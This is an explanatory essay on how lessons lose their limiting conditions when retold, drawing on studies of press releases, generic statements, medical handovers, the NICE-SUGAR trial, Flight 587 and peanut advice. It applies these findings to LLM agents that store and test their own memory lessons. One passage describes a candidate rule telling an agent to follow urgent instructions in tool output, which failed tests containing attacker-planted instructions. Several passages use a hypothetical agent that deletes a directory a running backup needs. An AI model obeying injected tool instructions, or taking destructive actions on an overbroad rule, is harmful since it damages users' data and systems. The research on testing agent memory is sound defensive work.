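A mathematical model published by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish in 2007 shows how prior beliefs can take over a chain. Suppose everyone in the chain starts with the same beliefs, which give each possible rule *h* a probability *p*(*h*). Each person sees some examples *d* produced by the previous person, updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule, and adopts a rule at random in proportion to its updated probability. If the rules that people hold at one step follow the distribution *p*(*h*), the probability of a rule *h*′ at the next step is

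$$\sum_{d} p(h' \mid d) \sum_{h} p(d \mid h)\, p(h) = \sum_{d} p(h' \mid d)\, p(d) = p(h')$$

Once a chain matches people's prior beliefs, it stays there. Under mild assumptions, a chain that starts anywhere else ends up there too. The last person's rule then depends on those prior beliefs and no longer on what the first person saw.

Kalish and colleagues tested this with chains of people learning how one quantity depends on another, each seeing only what the previous person had produced. Whatever relationship a chain began with, it usually ended as a rising straight line. The drift explanation for agents' lessons predicts a similar convergence when a language model keeps rewriting its own text. The parallel is incomplete because an agent that consolidates its lessons also sees new episodes, which can correct it.

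Some unusual details survive retelling well. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment in which ideas that broke one or two common expectations, such as a ghost that walks through walls, lasted better than ordinary or merely bizarre ideas. Information about how people deal with each other also survived better than other information. A backup that reads from an odd directory is unusual too, but probably not in a way that makes a good story.

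### Press releases

People in a chain of retellings work from memory, but press release writers can consult the original paper. In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories about the same research. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if its claim went beyond the one in the paper. The table shows the results in percent.

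| Type of exaggeration | Press releases | News stories, after an exaggerated release | News stories, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40 | 58 | 17 |
| A stronger claim about cause and effect | 33 | 81 | 18 |
| A claim about people based on research in animals | 36 | 86 | 10 |

More than a third of the releases on animal research had therefore dropped an important scope condition before any journalist wrote about the research. Journalists usually repeated any exaggeration in the release and seldom added their own when there was none. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated stories, since everyone may tend to overstate certain findings. But a journalist who reads only the release can't restore a condition it omits, and an agent that reads only a written lesson has the same problem.

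Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage. Writers can therefore leave out a claim's limits even when they gain nothing measurable by it.

### Sentences that mean "nearly always"

A claim can grow stronger in retelling even when its wording stays the same. A generic sentence, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", describes a whole category without a word like "some" or "most". Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman studied such sentences in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (2010), using invented animals. Participants often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true even when told that only 10% or 30% of lorches had them. When they read the sentence without figures, they took it to mean that nearly all lorches had purple feathers.

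Because of these two judgments, a writer and a reader can understand the same lesson differently. An agent that once freed space by deleting a cache directory can reasonably write, "Deleting the cache directory frees disk space." A reader may take this to mean that it nearly always works. Neither has made an obvious mistake, but the lesson now seems to rest on far more evidence than it does. Cimpian and colleagues also found that people accept generics more readily when they describe something dangerous or distinctive. This may be useful for warnings, but it also makes overbroad ones easier to believe.

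*How scientists communicate* (DeJesus, 2020) reports that generics were also widespread in a large sample of psychology articles, and that readers judged them more important than more specific statements.

*Generics in science communication* compared how scientists, laypeople and language models read such sentences. The researchers wrote 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine in three forms: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge. They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows how many points the other groups' ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople.

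| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople interpreted the generics more broadly than the scientists did, and the models interpreted them even more broadly. The researchers had predicted that the models would be more cautious than laypeople. The results suggest that an agent may read general statements more broadly than people do, although survey ratings don't show how a model would act on a lesson, and both models date from 2025.

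The models differed more when the researchers asked which wording best reports a statistically significant result of medium size. Among the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose the plain generic. DeepSeek chose "This study suggests" in 56% of its answers, while ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52%. In one answer, ChatGPT-5 wrote that hedging can "dilute the message".

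Switching to the past tense may not be enough to prevent overgeneralization. In *Generics in science communication*, participants overall read past-tense conclusions as narrower than generics, but the effect was stronger for psychologists than for laypeople and weaker for the models. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found no difference in how widely readers thought generic and past-tense headlines applied, though headlines with the word "some" seemed slightly narrower. Writing that deletion "freed disk space" may therefore do little to limit a lesson, and the writer may have to state the limit outright.

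### What two stories teach that one does not

Losing details also makes experience useful in new situations. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in *Schema induction and analogical transfer* (1983) with a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would have no effect. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they combine only at the tumour.

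Before seeing the puzzle, participants read a story with a similar solution. A general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined and only small groups can pass safely. The general divides the army, sends a small group down each road, and has them all arrive at once. Few details of this story would help a doctor, but its general principle, or schema, carries over to the puzzle.

People seldom extracted that principle from one story. Gick and Holyoak asked some participants to summarize the story and gave others the principle in words or as a diagram, but none of this helped much. Participants did better when they read two stories with the same kind of solution and described how the stories were alike. Many then worked out the principle, and those who described it better were more likely to solve the doctor's problem. The verbal statement and the diagram were also very helpful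 when participants had two stories.

The principle they needed is to split a force when the full force can't safely take a single path. If the nearest road were safe for the whole army, the general would have no reason to divide it. A good abstraction drops the mines and the fortress but keeps the constraint, because both stories share it. Comparing stories gives the writer a reason to keep some details and drop others, which summarizing a single episode doesn't. Most of the systems described so far write lessons from one episode at a time, although ExpeL also groups successes from different tasks.

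The researchers had chosen stories that shared a principle, but an agent has to decide for itself which episodes belong together. The grid-puzzle experiments showed how bad a lesson can be when a model merges the wrong episodes. Two successes also can't prove that a feature they share is necessary. The participants could tell that the constraint mattered because each story made clear why a direct attack would fail.

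### A space for what might go wrong

People record more when they have a labelled space to fill. Kiewra and colleagues describe an experiment in which students took notes on a lecture about creativity. Students who started with a blank page recorded 38% of the important ideas, while those given partial notes, which listed the main topics and left gaps for the rest, recorded 56% and did better on a test. Questions asked in advance have a similar effect. In another experiment, students who heard a question before each part of a lecture noted 20% of the critical information, compared with 2% for students who did not.

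Hospitals have applied the same idea to handovers, in which a doctor going off duty briefs the one taking over. As with a lesson, the person who has to act did not see what happened earlier. The I-PASS format divides a handover into five parts, whose initials make up its name:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened and the current plan.
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do.
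- **Situation awareness and contingency planning:** what might change, and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

The fourth part covers conditions and exceptions. The doctor going off duty has to consider what might go wrong even if the shift was uneventful, so the handoff can include a warning that no event in the record would have prompted.

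Amy Starmer and colleagues tested the format in nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. They compared admissions before and after the format was introduced, 10,740 in all. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Written and spoken handovers also included more of the key information, and the spoken ones took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4).

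The study compared hospitals before and after they changed their methods, but had no comparison group that kept the old ones, so other changes during the same period could have contributed to the improvement. Harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, going from 3.0 to 2.8 events per 100 admissions, which is evidence against a general improvement in patients' health or luck. The fall in errors was statistically significant at only six of the nine hospitals.

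Besides introducing a form, the hospitals had doctors attend workshops and practise handovers, and senior colleagues watched them and gave feedback. The study therefore can't show how much the space for contingencies contributed. It does show that handovers can be more complete without taking noticeably longer.

### Notes as reminders

People often manage well with poor notes because they remember part of what the notes leave out. Kiewra (1985), in *Providing the Instructor's Notes*, reviews experiments that compared students' own notes with complete notes from the instructor. In one, students took a factual test soon after the lecture. Those who had reviewed their own notes answered 93% correctly, compared with 71% for those who had taken notes but reviewed the instructor's. Kiewra attributes this to students' own notes acting as cues that bring back more of the lecture than someone else's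 notes do.

The advantage disappears as memory fades. In another experiment, students took the test two days after the lecture.

| What students did | Factual test score |
|---|---|
| Attended, reviewed their own notes and the instructor's | 71% |
| Missed the lecture, reviewed the instructor's notes | 69% |
| Attended, reviewed their own notes | 51% |
| Missed the lecture, had no notes | 33% |

Students who missed a lecture but read complete notes did much better than students who attended and relied on their own notes, which contained about 35% of the important ideas. So complete notes can replace the experience, at least for facts. The type of notes made no difference on questions that required students to apply or combine ideas.

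An agent reading a lesson in a new session is like a student who missed the lecture and has only a classmate's incomplete notes, a group the experiment didn't include. The agent may have written the lesson itself, but it has no memory of the episode, so reading the lesson can't remind it of what was left out. The investor who wrote down "100 million barrels" had heard the condition and might have remembered it on seeing the figure again. A doctor who takes over a patient can telephone the colleague who left. An agent that reads "When the disk is full, delete the cache directory" can't remember the episode or call someone who does, and unless the system lets it open the original episode, it can't find out that the episode included a check for a backup.

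## Three human lessons that outran their conditions

When a lesson in medicine or aviation fails, people can often compare the original evidence with what they taught. Three lessons, about blood sugar, aircraft rudders and peanuts, have records detailed enough for this comparison. These lessons are well known because they failed, so they can't show how often lessons fail this way.

### Normal blood sugar in intensive care

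Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, even if they have never had diabetes. In *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* (2001), Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues tested whether lowering blood sugar to normal with insulin would help. Their patients were adults on ventilators in the surgical intensive care unit of one hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Tight control reduced deaths in hospital by 34% and bloodstream infections by 46%.

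The conclusion in the paper's abstract covers only patients "in the surgical intensive care unit", but the title refers to critically ill patients in general. The lesson that spread was closer to the title. Medicine Matters published a description of tight control as the first treatment since mechanical ventilation to reduce deaths in intensive care by so much. By 2008, professional bodies including the American Diabetes Association were recommending it for intensive care patients, although some doctors seldom used it.

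*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) tested the broader lesson in a trial called NICE-SUGAR. The table compares the two trials, with blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre. Details of the first trial come from Wiki Journal Club's *Leuven Surgical Trial*.

| | Leuven, 2001 | NICE-SUGAR, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,548, surgical | 6,104, surgical and medical |
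| Hospitals | 1 | 42 |
| Target with tight control | 80–110 | 81–108 |
| Target in the comparison group | 180–200 | 180 or less |
| Deaths with tight control | 34% lower (in hospital) | 10% higher (27.5% against 24.9%, within 90 days) |

In NICE-SUGAR, tight blood sugar control led to about one extra death for every 38 patients. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio of death ran from 1.02 to 1.28. Blood sugar fell dangerously low in 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of the others.

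Among the surgical patients in NICE-SUGAR, 24.5% died under tight control and 19.8% in the comparison group. Limiting the lesson to surgical patients, the obvious candidate for the missing condition, would therefore still have left it wrong in these hospitals.

Feeding may also explain the different results. Surgical patients often receive a lot of glucose and calories early in their stay, according to Critical Care Reviews' *Leuven 1*. In NICE-SUGAR, patients averaged fewer than 900 calories a day over the first two weeks, mostly through the gut. Doctors in Leuven also aimed to keep the comparison group's blood sugar at 180 or above, whereas the comparison group in NICE-SUGAR averaged 144. The Leuven result may therefore show that high blood sugar is harmful, not that normal blood sugar is best.

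Finfer and colleagues could not tell whether the harm came from low blood sugar, the insulin itself or something particular to their trial. The two trials differed in several ways, so comparing them doesn't reveal which difference mattered. The lesson had lost its setting, including the kind of patient, the feeding and the comparison group. It had also lost a detail that affects how strong the evidence was, which is that the striking result came from a single hospital.

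### The rudder and Flight 587

In 1996, American Airlines began developing a course on recovering from upsets, in which an airliner rolls or pitches far beyond its normal range. A review had found that loss of control was the leading cause of large airliner accidents over the previous decade, and their pilots generally had no training in recovery. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recounts the course's history in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), its report on a later crash.

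Pilots normally roll an airliner with movable panels on its wings. The rudder, on the tail fin, swings the nose left or right, which also rolls the aircraft after a delay. At a high angle of attack, when the wings meet the air at a steep angle, the rudder rolls the aircraft more effectively than the wing panels do. The course taught pilots to add some rudder in that situation.

The course materials included conditions on rudder use. In a training video, the instructor told pilots to use small amounts of rudder and apply them smoothly. But the booklet that the pilots of Flight 587 received in 1997 also listed responses to wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft. One entry was just "High AOA maneuvering = RUDDER", where AOA stands for angle of attack.

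A simulator exercise gave pilots a more misleading lesson. They took off behind a simulated Boeing 747, and their aircraft suddenly rolled past 90 degrees. The software ignored the pilots' controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed, to make sure the aircraft rolled that far. The pilots didn't know this, so they could conclude that wake turbulence was extremely dangerous and that large control inputs had little effect at first. In reports from real flights, pilots of large airliners usually estimated the bank at 30 degrees or less, and never at more than 60.

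On November 12, 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew into its wake. The aircraft was not in an upset or about to enter one. The first officer, who was flying, pushed the right rudder pedal and then alternated between full left and full right rudder. Within about seven seconds, the tail fin broke off under roughly twice the maximum load designers expect in service. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

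The investigators divided responsibility as follows:

| Factor | What the NTSB concluded |
|---|---|
| Pilot | The probable cause was the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" rudder inputs. He tended to overreact to wake turbulence. |
| Training | Elements of the course contributed. The classroom teaching encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control roll in upsets, including those from wake turbulence. The simulator exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated view of wake turbulence and led him to associate it with aggressive recovery. |
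| Aircraft | Characteristics of the rudder system contributed. It became more sensitive as speed increased and had the lightest pedal forces of the airliners compared. The fin itself met its design requirements. |

Two of the board's five members wanted to list the training ahead of the aircraft. Investigators had found no unusual rudder use by this pilot before he took the course. When a captain questioned his rapid, alternating rudder inputs on another flight in 1997, the pilot insisted that the course had told him to use the rudder that way. The two members also argued that the rudder system had not been an issue in some 16 million flight hours. But the report lists five earlier flights of the A300-600 and the similar A310 in which crews used the rudder pedals and the load on the fin exceeded the expected maximum, three of them before the course existed.

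The lesson about the rudder lacked adequate warnings about high speed and reversing direction. In 1991, the pilot of an A310 near Moscow pushed the left and right pedals alternately, to about a third of their full travel. At high speed, this loaded the fin to about one and a half times the expected maximum, but at low speed it did not produce high loads. On the A300-600, the pedals also move less as speed increases. At Flight 587's speed, the first officer could reach full rudder with about 30% of the pedal movement needed on the ground, and his training hadn't explained this.

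Many pilots had also learned a rule about speed that was too broad. Engineers define an aircraft's design maneuvering speed as the highest speed at which it can withstand one abrupt, full control input. They consider pitch, roll and yaw separately, and assume that the aircraft returns to steady flight after the input. In a handbook for pilots, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended this protection to "any combination of flight control usage" below that speed. A manager at American told investigators that most of the airline's pilots believed alternating full rudder inputs were safe below maneuvering speed, but Flight 587 was below that speed when its fin broke off.

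### Keeping peanuts from infants

Cautions can also be too broad. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanut to children at high risk of allergies before age three, according to EBSCO's *Consumption of Peanut Products During Infancy May Reduce the Incidence of Peanut Allergy*. It also advised the mothers of such children to avoid peanut while pregnant or nursing.

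This advice had much weaker support than the lesson about blood sugar. Avoiding peanut protects a child who is already allergic to it. The advice was also meant to prevent the allergy from developing, but no trial had shown that avoidance did this. In the United States, reported peanut allergy among children rose from 0.4% in 1997 to 1.4% in 2008. This rise gave no sign that the advice was working, though it doesn't prove the advice was harmful, because the figures are self-reported and other things may have changed.

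A comparison between countries suggested the opposite approach. According to Haydek, in *LEAP*, Jewish children in Israel had much lower rates of peanut allergy than Jewish children in the United Kingdom, and the notable difference between them was that the Israeli children first ate peanut at a younger age.

*Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of the LEAP trial, which tested this idea. The researchers randomly assigned 640 infants, aged 4 to 11 months and with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until age five. By then, 17% of the children who avoided peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3% of those who ate it. Avoidance therefore led to about one extra allergy for every seven of these high-risk children.

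Families and doctors would have found this hard to see. Of the children who avoided peanut, 83% did not develop the allergy, so a doctor who gave the advice would have seen it seem to work in about five cases out of six. A family that followed the advice couldn't find out what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, an agent with the lesson "Never delete a cache directory" would leave disks full without discovering that deletion is usually safe.

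The advice was the same for children who were already allergic and those who were only at risk. Peanut is dangerous for the first group, but eating it early is protective for most of the second. "Give peanut to infants" would also be too broad. According to an NHS summary, the researchers excluded the about 10% of infants who reacted strongly to a peanut skin test, because they feared severe reactions. The infants who ate peanut did so at least three times a week, as Fleischer and colleagues (2015) note in their interim guidance, so the trial doesn't show that an occasional taste is enough.

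### What people could have known at the time

Criticizing these lessons now that we know the results risks outcome bias. It is fairer to ask whether people could have known the missing condition at the time, and what they would have lost by drawing a narrower lesson if the broad one had been right.

Doctors could have known that the blood sugar lesson was uncertain, but not which condition it lacked. In 2005, Bellomo and Egi argued in the title of an article that doctors should wait for NICE-SUGAR, a trial on which Bellomo was an investigator. In 2006, the Leuven group reported no overall difference in deaths among 1,200 medical patients, according to the American Thoracic Society's *Intensive insulin therapy*. Tight control seemed to harm patients who stayed less than three days and help those who stayed longer. A careful writer might have limited the lesson to long stays, but tight control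 still increased deaths in NICE-SUGAR, which recruited patients expected to need at least three days of intensive care.

Waiting was also risky, because if the Leuven result had held everywhere, limiting tight control to similar surgical units would have led to many avoidable deaths. Those recommending tight control could have avoided some of this dilemma by stating that the evidence came mainly from one hospital and letting doctors judge how similar their own patients were to that hospital's. Even after NICE-SUGAR, Finfer and colleagues could not rule out a benefit for some patients.

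Pediatricians could have known in 2000 that there was little evidence for avoiding peanut, even though they couldn't yet have known that eating it early would prevent most cases of the allergy. The American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its advice in 2008, seven years before LEAP. Advising only children already allergic to peanut to avoid it would have kept the known benefit, and would have done harm only if eating peanut early had turned out to cause allergies, which seemed possible at the time.

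In May 1997, an American Airlines manager wrote that it was "exceptionally dangerous" to teach pilots to use the rudder as the main way to control roll at high angles of attack. That August, representatives of Boeing, Airbus and the FAA called the course "excellent" but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. American replied that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder first, and it added a reminder about small, smooth inputs to its video. These critics were mainly worried about spins and loss of control, not about the fin breaking off.

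Airbus had some evidence of that danger. After pilots lost control of an American Airlines A300-600 in May 1997, Airbus staff warned in an internal memo that the load on the plane's fin could have reached one and a half times the expected maximum. Inspections soon afterwards found no damage to the fin, but a more thorough inspection in 2002 found some.

A general warning against using the rudder could have led to deaths, because a pilot may need full rudder if an engine fails just after takeoff. The NTSB asked the FAA to ensure that new training did not weaken this skill, and it still wanted airlines to teach upset recovery. A warning against rapidly alternating full rudder inputs would not have created this danger, because no situation requires them, according to the industry's revised training guide.

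Engineers already knew that the protection at maneuvering speed covered only a single control input, so the FAA could have included that condition in its handbook in a few words.

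## Writing conditions into lessons and testing them

One proposal for preventing such omissions is to require every lesson to state when it applies, when it does not, and what evidence supports this. The system would also test each lesson before storing it.

Giving lessons a place to record conditions is the easier part. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose lessons have separate fields for a trigger condition, the steps to take, an optional negative example and the source trajectory. One lesson applies when a task requires removing everything from a shopping cart, and its step is to empty the cart with a single command instead of removing items one by one. On AppWorld, such lessons raised one measure of success by up to 14.3 percentage points on new tasks.

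But a model can fill in every field and still leave out the exceptions. The negative examples in Fang and colleagues' paper describe wrong actions, such as retrying a failed payment without adding a payment method, not cases in which the lesson itself is wrong. Before grouping lessons to merge, their system also removes names and purposes from the description of each step. The system instructs the model to remove only context that doesn't affect the operation, but a model often can't tell from one episode which context that is. The system then stores the merged lessons without testing them.

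### Four parts and three sets of tests

Tang and colleagues built the system that narrowed the calendar rule about rescheduling. After each episode, a model proposes up to three lessons, each with four parts. One lesson about booking flights looks like this:

- **Precondition:** the user asks for a round-trip flight and gives the origin, destination and dates.
- **Behavior change:** before searching, select "round trip" and fill in both dates.
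- **Expected effect:** the search is for a round trip and includes both dates.
- **Verifier:** a program that checks the booking database.

A small language model or a hand-written rule scores, from 0 to 1, how well the current situation matches the lesson's precondition. The software applies the lesson only if the score is at least 0.5.

To test a lesson, the system applies it without adding it to permanent memory. The agent attempts three sets of tasks with and without the lesson: 8 target cases that match the precondition but differ from the original task, 16 boundary cases, and 16 tasks it has already solved. The boundary cases come from old tasks, altered versions of the original task, and new tasks that a language model generates. Some barely meet or barely miss the precondition, and others resemble the original task but require different behavior.

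If Δ(*x*) is the change in score on task *x*, the system calculates

$$G = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\Delta(x), \qquad P = \frac{\text{failed boundary cases}}{|F|}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R}\max(-\Delta(x),\,0)$$

*G* is the average gain on the target cases *T*. *P* is the share of the boundary cases *F* in which the score falls or the expected effect doesn't appear. *D* is the average loss on the solved tasks *R*, and it ignores gains so that they can't cancel out losses. With scores from 0 to 1, the system stores the lesson only if

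$$G \ge 0.03, \qquad P \le 0.05, \qquad D \le 0.01$$

One failure in 16 boundary cases is 6.25%, so a single failure is enough to block a lesson.

If a lesson helps on the target cases but fails the other tests, the system may try once to narrow the lesson's precondition. It looks for a condition that excludes the failures and keeps the cases where the lesson was safe. To judge whether one exists, it takes the best candidate and adds the share of safe cases it would exclude to the share of failures it would let through. The total was 0.07 for the calendar rule, which the system narrowed successfully.

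The total for a rule to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output was 0.31. The rule helped on several target cases but failed 5 of 16 boundary cases, some of which contained instructions planted by an attacker. No narrower precondition cleanly separated the failures from the safe cases, so the system rejected the rule.

A narrowed lesson has to pass a new set of tests before the system accepts it. Once a lesson is in memory, the system keeps checking whether it has the expected effect, and stops using it if it fails too often.

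### Repairing the cache lesson

The short cache lesson could go through the same process. Its precondition is that the disk is full, its behavior change is to delete the cache directory, and its expected effect is free space on the disk. The verifier has to check both that the disk has space and that all backups are intact. The tests run on copies of the server, so mistakes do no damage. All the numbers in the table are invented.

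| Test | Requirement | Original lesson | Narrowed lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on 8 target cases | At least 3 points | 37.5 points (from 4 solved to 7) | 25 points (from 4 solved to 6) |
| Failures in 16 boundary cases | At most 5% | 12.5% (2 cases) | 0% |
| Loss on 16 solved tasks | At most 1 point | 0 points | 0 points |

A backup is running in two of the boundary cases, and following the original lesson ruins both backups. The system narrows the precondition to "The disk is full, and the list of running programs shows no backup reading the cache directory." It then builds 16 new boundary cases, three with a running backup, and the revised lesson passes them all.

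The narrowed lesson solves one fewer target case. In that case, the agent never lists the running programs, so the software can't confirm the precondition and doesn't apply the lesson. Narrowing changes only the precondition, so it can't add an instruction to check what is running. A better repair would make the check part of the behavior: "List the running programs, and delete the cache directory only if no backup is reading it." The system would have to propose this as a new lesson.

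Tang and colleagues' system stores the test cases and results with each lesson. A later reader could therefore see that the condition was more than a sensible guess, because the original lesson had failed two tests in which a backup was running.

### Results with and without the tests

The table compares this system with three others that don't test lessons in this way. ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet are the note-keeping systems described earlier, and A-Mem links related memories and updates them. A harmful lesson is one the system kept even though it lowered scores on separate test tasks. The figures are percentages, with gains and losses in percentage points.

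| System and model | Gain on target cases | Boundary failures | Loss on solved tasks | Harmful lessons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 9.4 | 14.8 | 4.4 | 10.9 |
| ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.8 | 11.6 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Tang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.9 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| A-Mem, GPT-4o mini | 9.9 | 13.2 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Tang and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 12.5 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

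With both models, testing cut the harm by roughly half or more, and the remaining lessons were more useful. These measures favor the method somewhat, because they resemble the tests it uses to select lessons. But the method also did better on ordinary benchmarks. With GPT-4o, the agent solved 39.2% of WebArena tasks, compared with 36.7% for the best other method using that model.

The low rate of harmful lessons is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by benchmark, where the rate exceeds 3.6% on 10 of 14 benchmarks and reaches 13.1% on one that tests memory of long conversations. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the breakdown may cover lessons that the system had not yet screened.

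The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version of the system | Gain on target cases | Boundary failures | Harmful lessons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.9 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Free-form lessons instead of four parts | 9.2 | 16.7 | 11.3 |
| No boundary cases | 11.7 | 18.6 | 10.6 |
| No previously solved tasks | 12.2 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| No narrowing | 10.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
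| A language model as judge instead of a verifier | 10.1 | 13.8 | 9.4 |

Writing lessons in free form did about as much damage as leaving out the boundary cases. This could be because free-form lessons have vaguer conditions, or because the software can't control when they apply. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Each lesson needs 40 test cases, and the agent may have to attempt each one twice. With three lessons per episode, testing the lessons from a single task can take up to 240 attempts, not counting any needed to narrow them.

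### Ripple-down rules

An older method, ripple-down rules, adds an exception to a rule only after the rule fails. In the 1980s, a medical program called Garvan ES1 added comments to laboratory reports to help general practitioners. Its rules were frustrating to maintain, so Paul Compton and his colleague Jansen developed the method. They argued, as Compton summarizes in *Ripple Down Rules*, that experts can't explain how they reach a conclusion and can only justify it in a particular context, so a system has to collect their knowledge case by case.

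Richards (2009) illustrates the method with animals in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*. Suppose a system has a rule that croaking animals are frogs, and stores the frog that prompted the rule. It then misclassifies a toad as a frog. An expert compares the two animals and picks a feature that distinguishes them, such as the toad's short back legs. The system uses this feature to add an exception to the frog rule, and stores the toad with the exception. Each stored example is called a cornerstone case.

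In the standard method, nobody edits or deletes the original rule. The exception can affect only animals that the frog rule already covers, so it doesn't change conclusions about leopards. As a further safeguard, Compton and Jansen rechecked every cornerstone case after each change.

The cache lesson could have the same structure:

- If the disk is full, delete the cache directory. *Case: the original episode.*
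  - Exception: if a backup is reading the directory, wait for it to finish. *Case: the episode in which the agent ruined a backup.*

The two cases work like one of Winston's near misses, and an expert identifies the difference that matters. Because the system never rewrites its rules, the exception can't disappear during consolidation, and anyone who doubts the exception can look up the case behind it.

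The method worked well in practice. According to Richards, a commercial version had processed about 30 million patient reports by 2009. Adding a rule took an expert about a minute on average, even when the system had thousands. Exceptions to exceptions usually went only two or three levels deep.

Ripple-down rules require an expert who notices each mistake. In a pathology laboratory, an expert can catch a wrong comment before it reaches the doctor. An agent that deletes a directory may have no such reviewer, in which case it deletes a backup the first time it meets an exception to its lesson. Tang and colleagues' tests are meant to find that failure before the agent acts on the lesson.

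### Boundary cases nobody thought of

The tests can find it only if one of them includes a running backup. If backups run during 1 task in 100 and the system picks its 16 boundary cases at random, there is an 85% chance that none includes a backup.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, eight targeted tests exposed about twice as many bad lessons as eight random ones. But a model that invents tests has the same gaps in its knowledge as a model that writes lessons, especially about local details such as which directory a particular server's backup reads.

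The paper proves that a stricter version of the gate reliably limits a lesson's failure rate. The proof applies only to the kinds of cases that the system generates, so it doesn't cover hazards that never appear in them. Sixteen cases are also too few for such a guarantee. To be 95% confident that a lesson fails fewer than 1 in 20 boundary cases, a system would need 59 passes in a row.

A system can sometimes recognize an unfamiliar case without having anticipated it. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* aims for programs that detect when a case is beyond their competence and ask for help. Richards describes one approach, a ripple-down rules system that records the features seen with each conclusion and warns the pathologist when a new case has a feature not yet recorded with that conclusion. An agent could similarly record which programs were running each time it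 safely deleted the directory, and ask the user when a new one is running.

Most unfamiliar features are harmless, so such a system can produce many unnecessary warnings. The researchers needed filters, for example to stop the program from checking an ovulation-related value in male patients. Someone has to write those filters, and an overly broad one could suppress the warning about the backup.

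### Tasks without a verifier, and lessons that are too narrow

For many tasks, such as writing an email in the right tone or giving sound advice, no program can check whether the agent did well. Tang and colleagues exclude such tasks from their tests. A language model could judge them instead, but this made the system much less reliable even on tasks that a program can check. With a model as judge, 9.4% of the lessons the system kept were harmful, more than with ACE, which doesn't run these tests.

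Even a good verifier checks only what its designers told it to check. If the verifier for the cache lesson checks only for free space, the original lesson passes every test. Testing would then make the lesson more dangerous, because readers would have more reason to trust it.

Narrow lessons are also less useful. The calendar rule lost about a quarter of its benefit when the system narrowed it, and the cache lesson in the invented example lost a third. A system can avoid harm by accepting almost no lessons. Tang and colleagues tried a more conservative version of their gate, which did little harm but brought much smaller gains. Narrowing is a compromise between storing a broad lesson and rejecting it. Without narrowing, the average gain fell from 12.9 to 10.6 points, while harm rose only slightly.

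### Do agents read the conditions?

A condition in a lesson helps only if it changes what the agent does. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered agents' memories to test how much the agents rely on them. The study covered four memory systems, including ExpeL and ReasoningBank, with 13 models and nine benchmarks. The researchers emptied raw episodes, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with episodes from unrelated tasks. They also emptied lessons, inserted error codes into them, or replaced them with strings of symbols or irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion."

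Changing the episodes affected agents much more than changing the lessons. In ALFWorld, a team of agents running on Qwen3-235B succeeded in 78.4% of tasks with its normal memory. Success fell to 47.8% when the researchers replaced one set of episodes with unrelated ones, but only to 77.6% when they replaced the lessons with symbols. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of episodes lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%, while altering the lessons had little effect.

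ReasoningBank shows the agent only lessons. Removing them lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but replacing them with nonsense usually made little difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents may benefit from the format or mere presence of the text rather than its meaning.

This seems to conflict with experiments by Nakayashiki and by Liang and colleagues, in which agents followed bad lessons.

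Averaging explains part of the conflict, because lessons that help with some tasks and cause failures in others can leave average performance almost unchanged. Replacing those lessons with symbols removes both effects.

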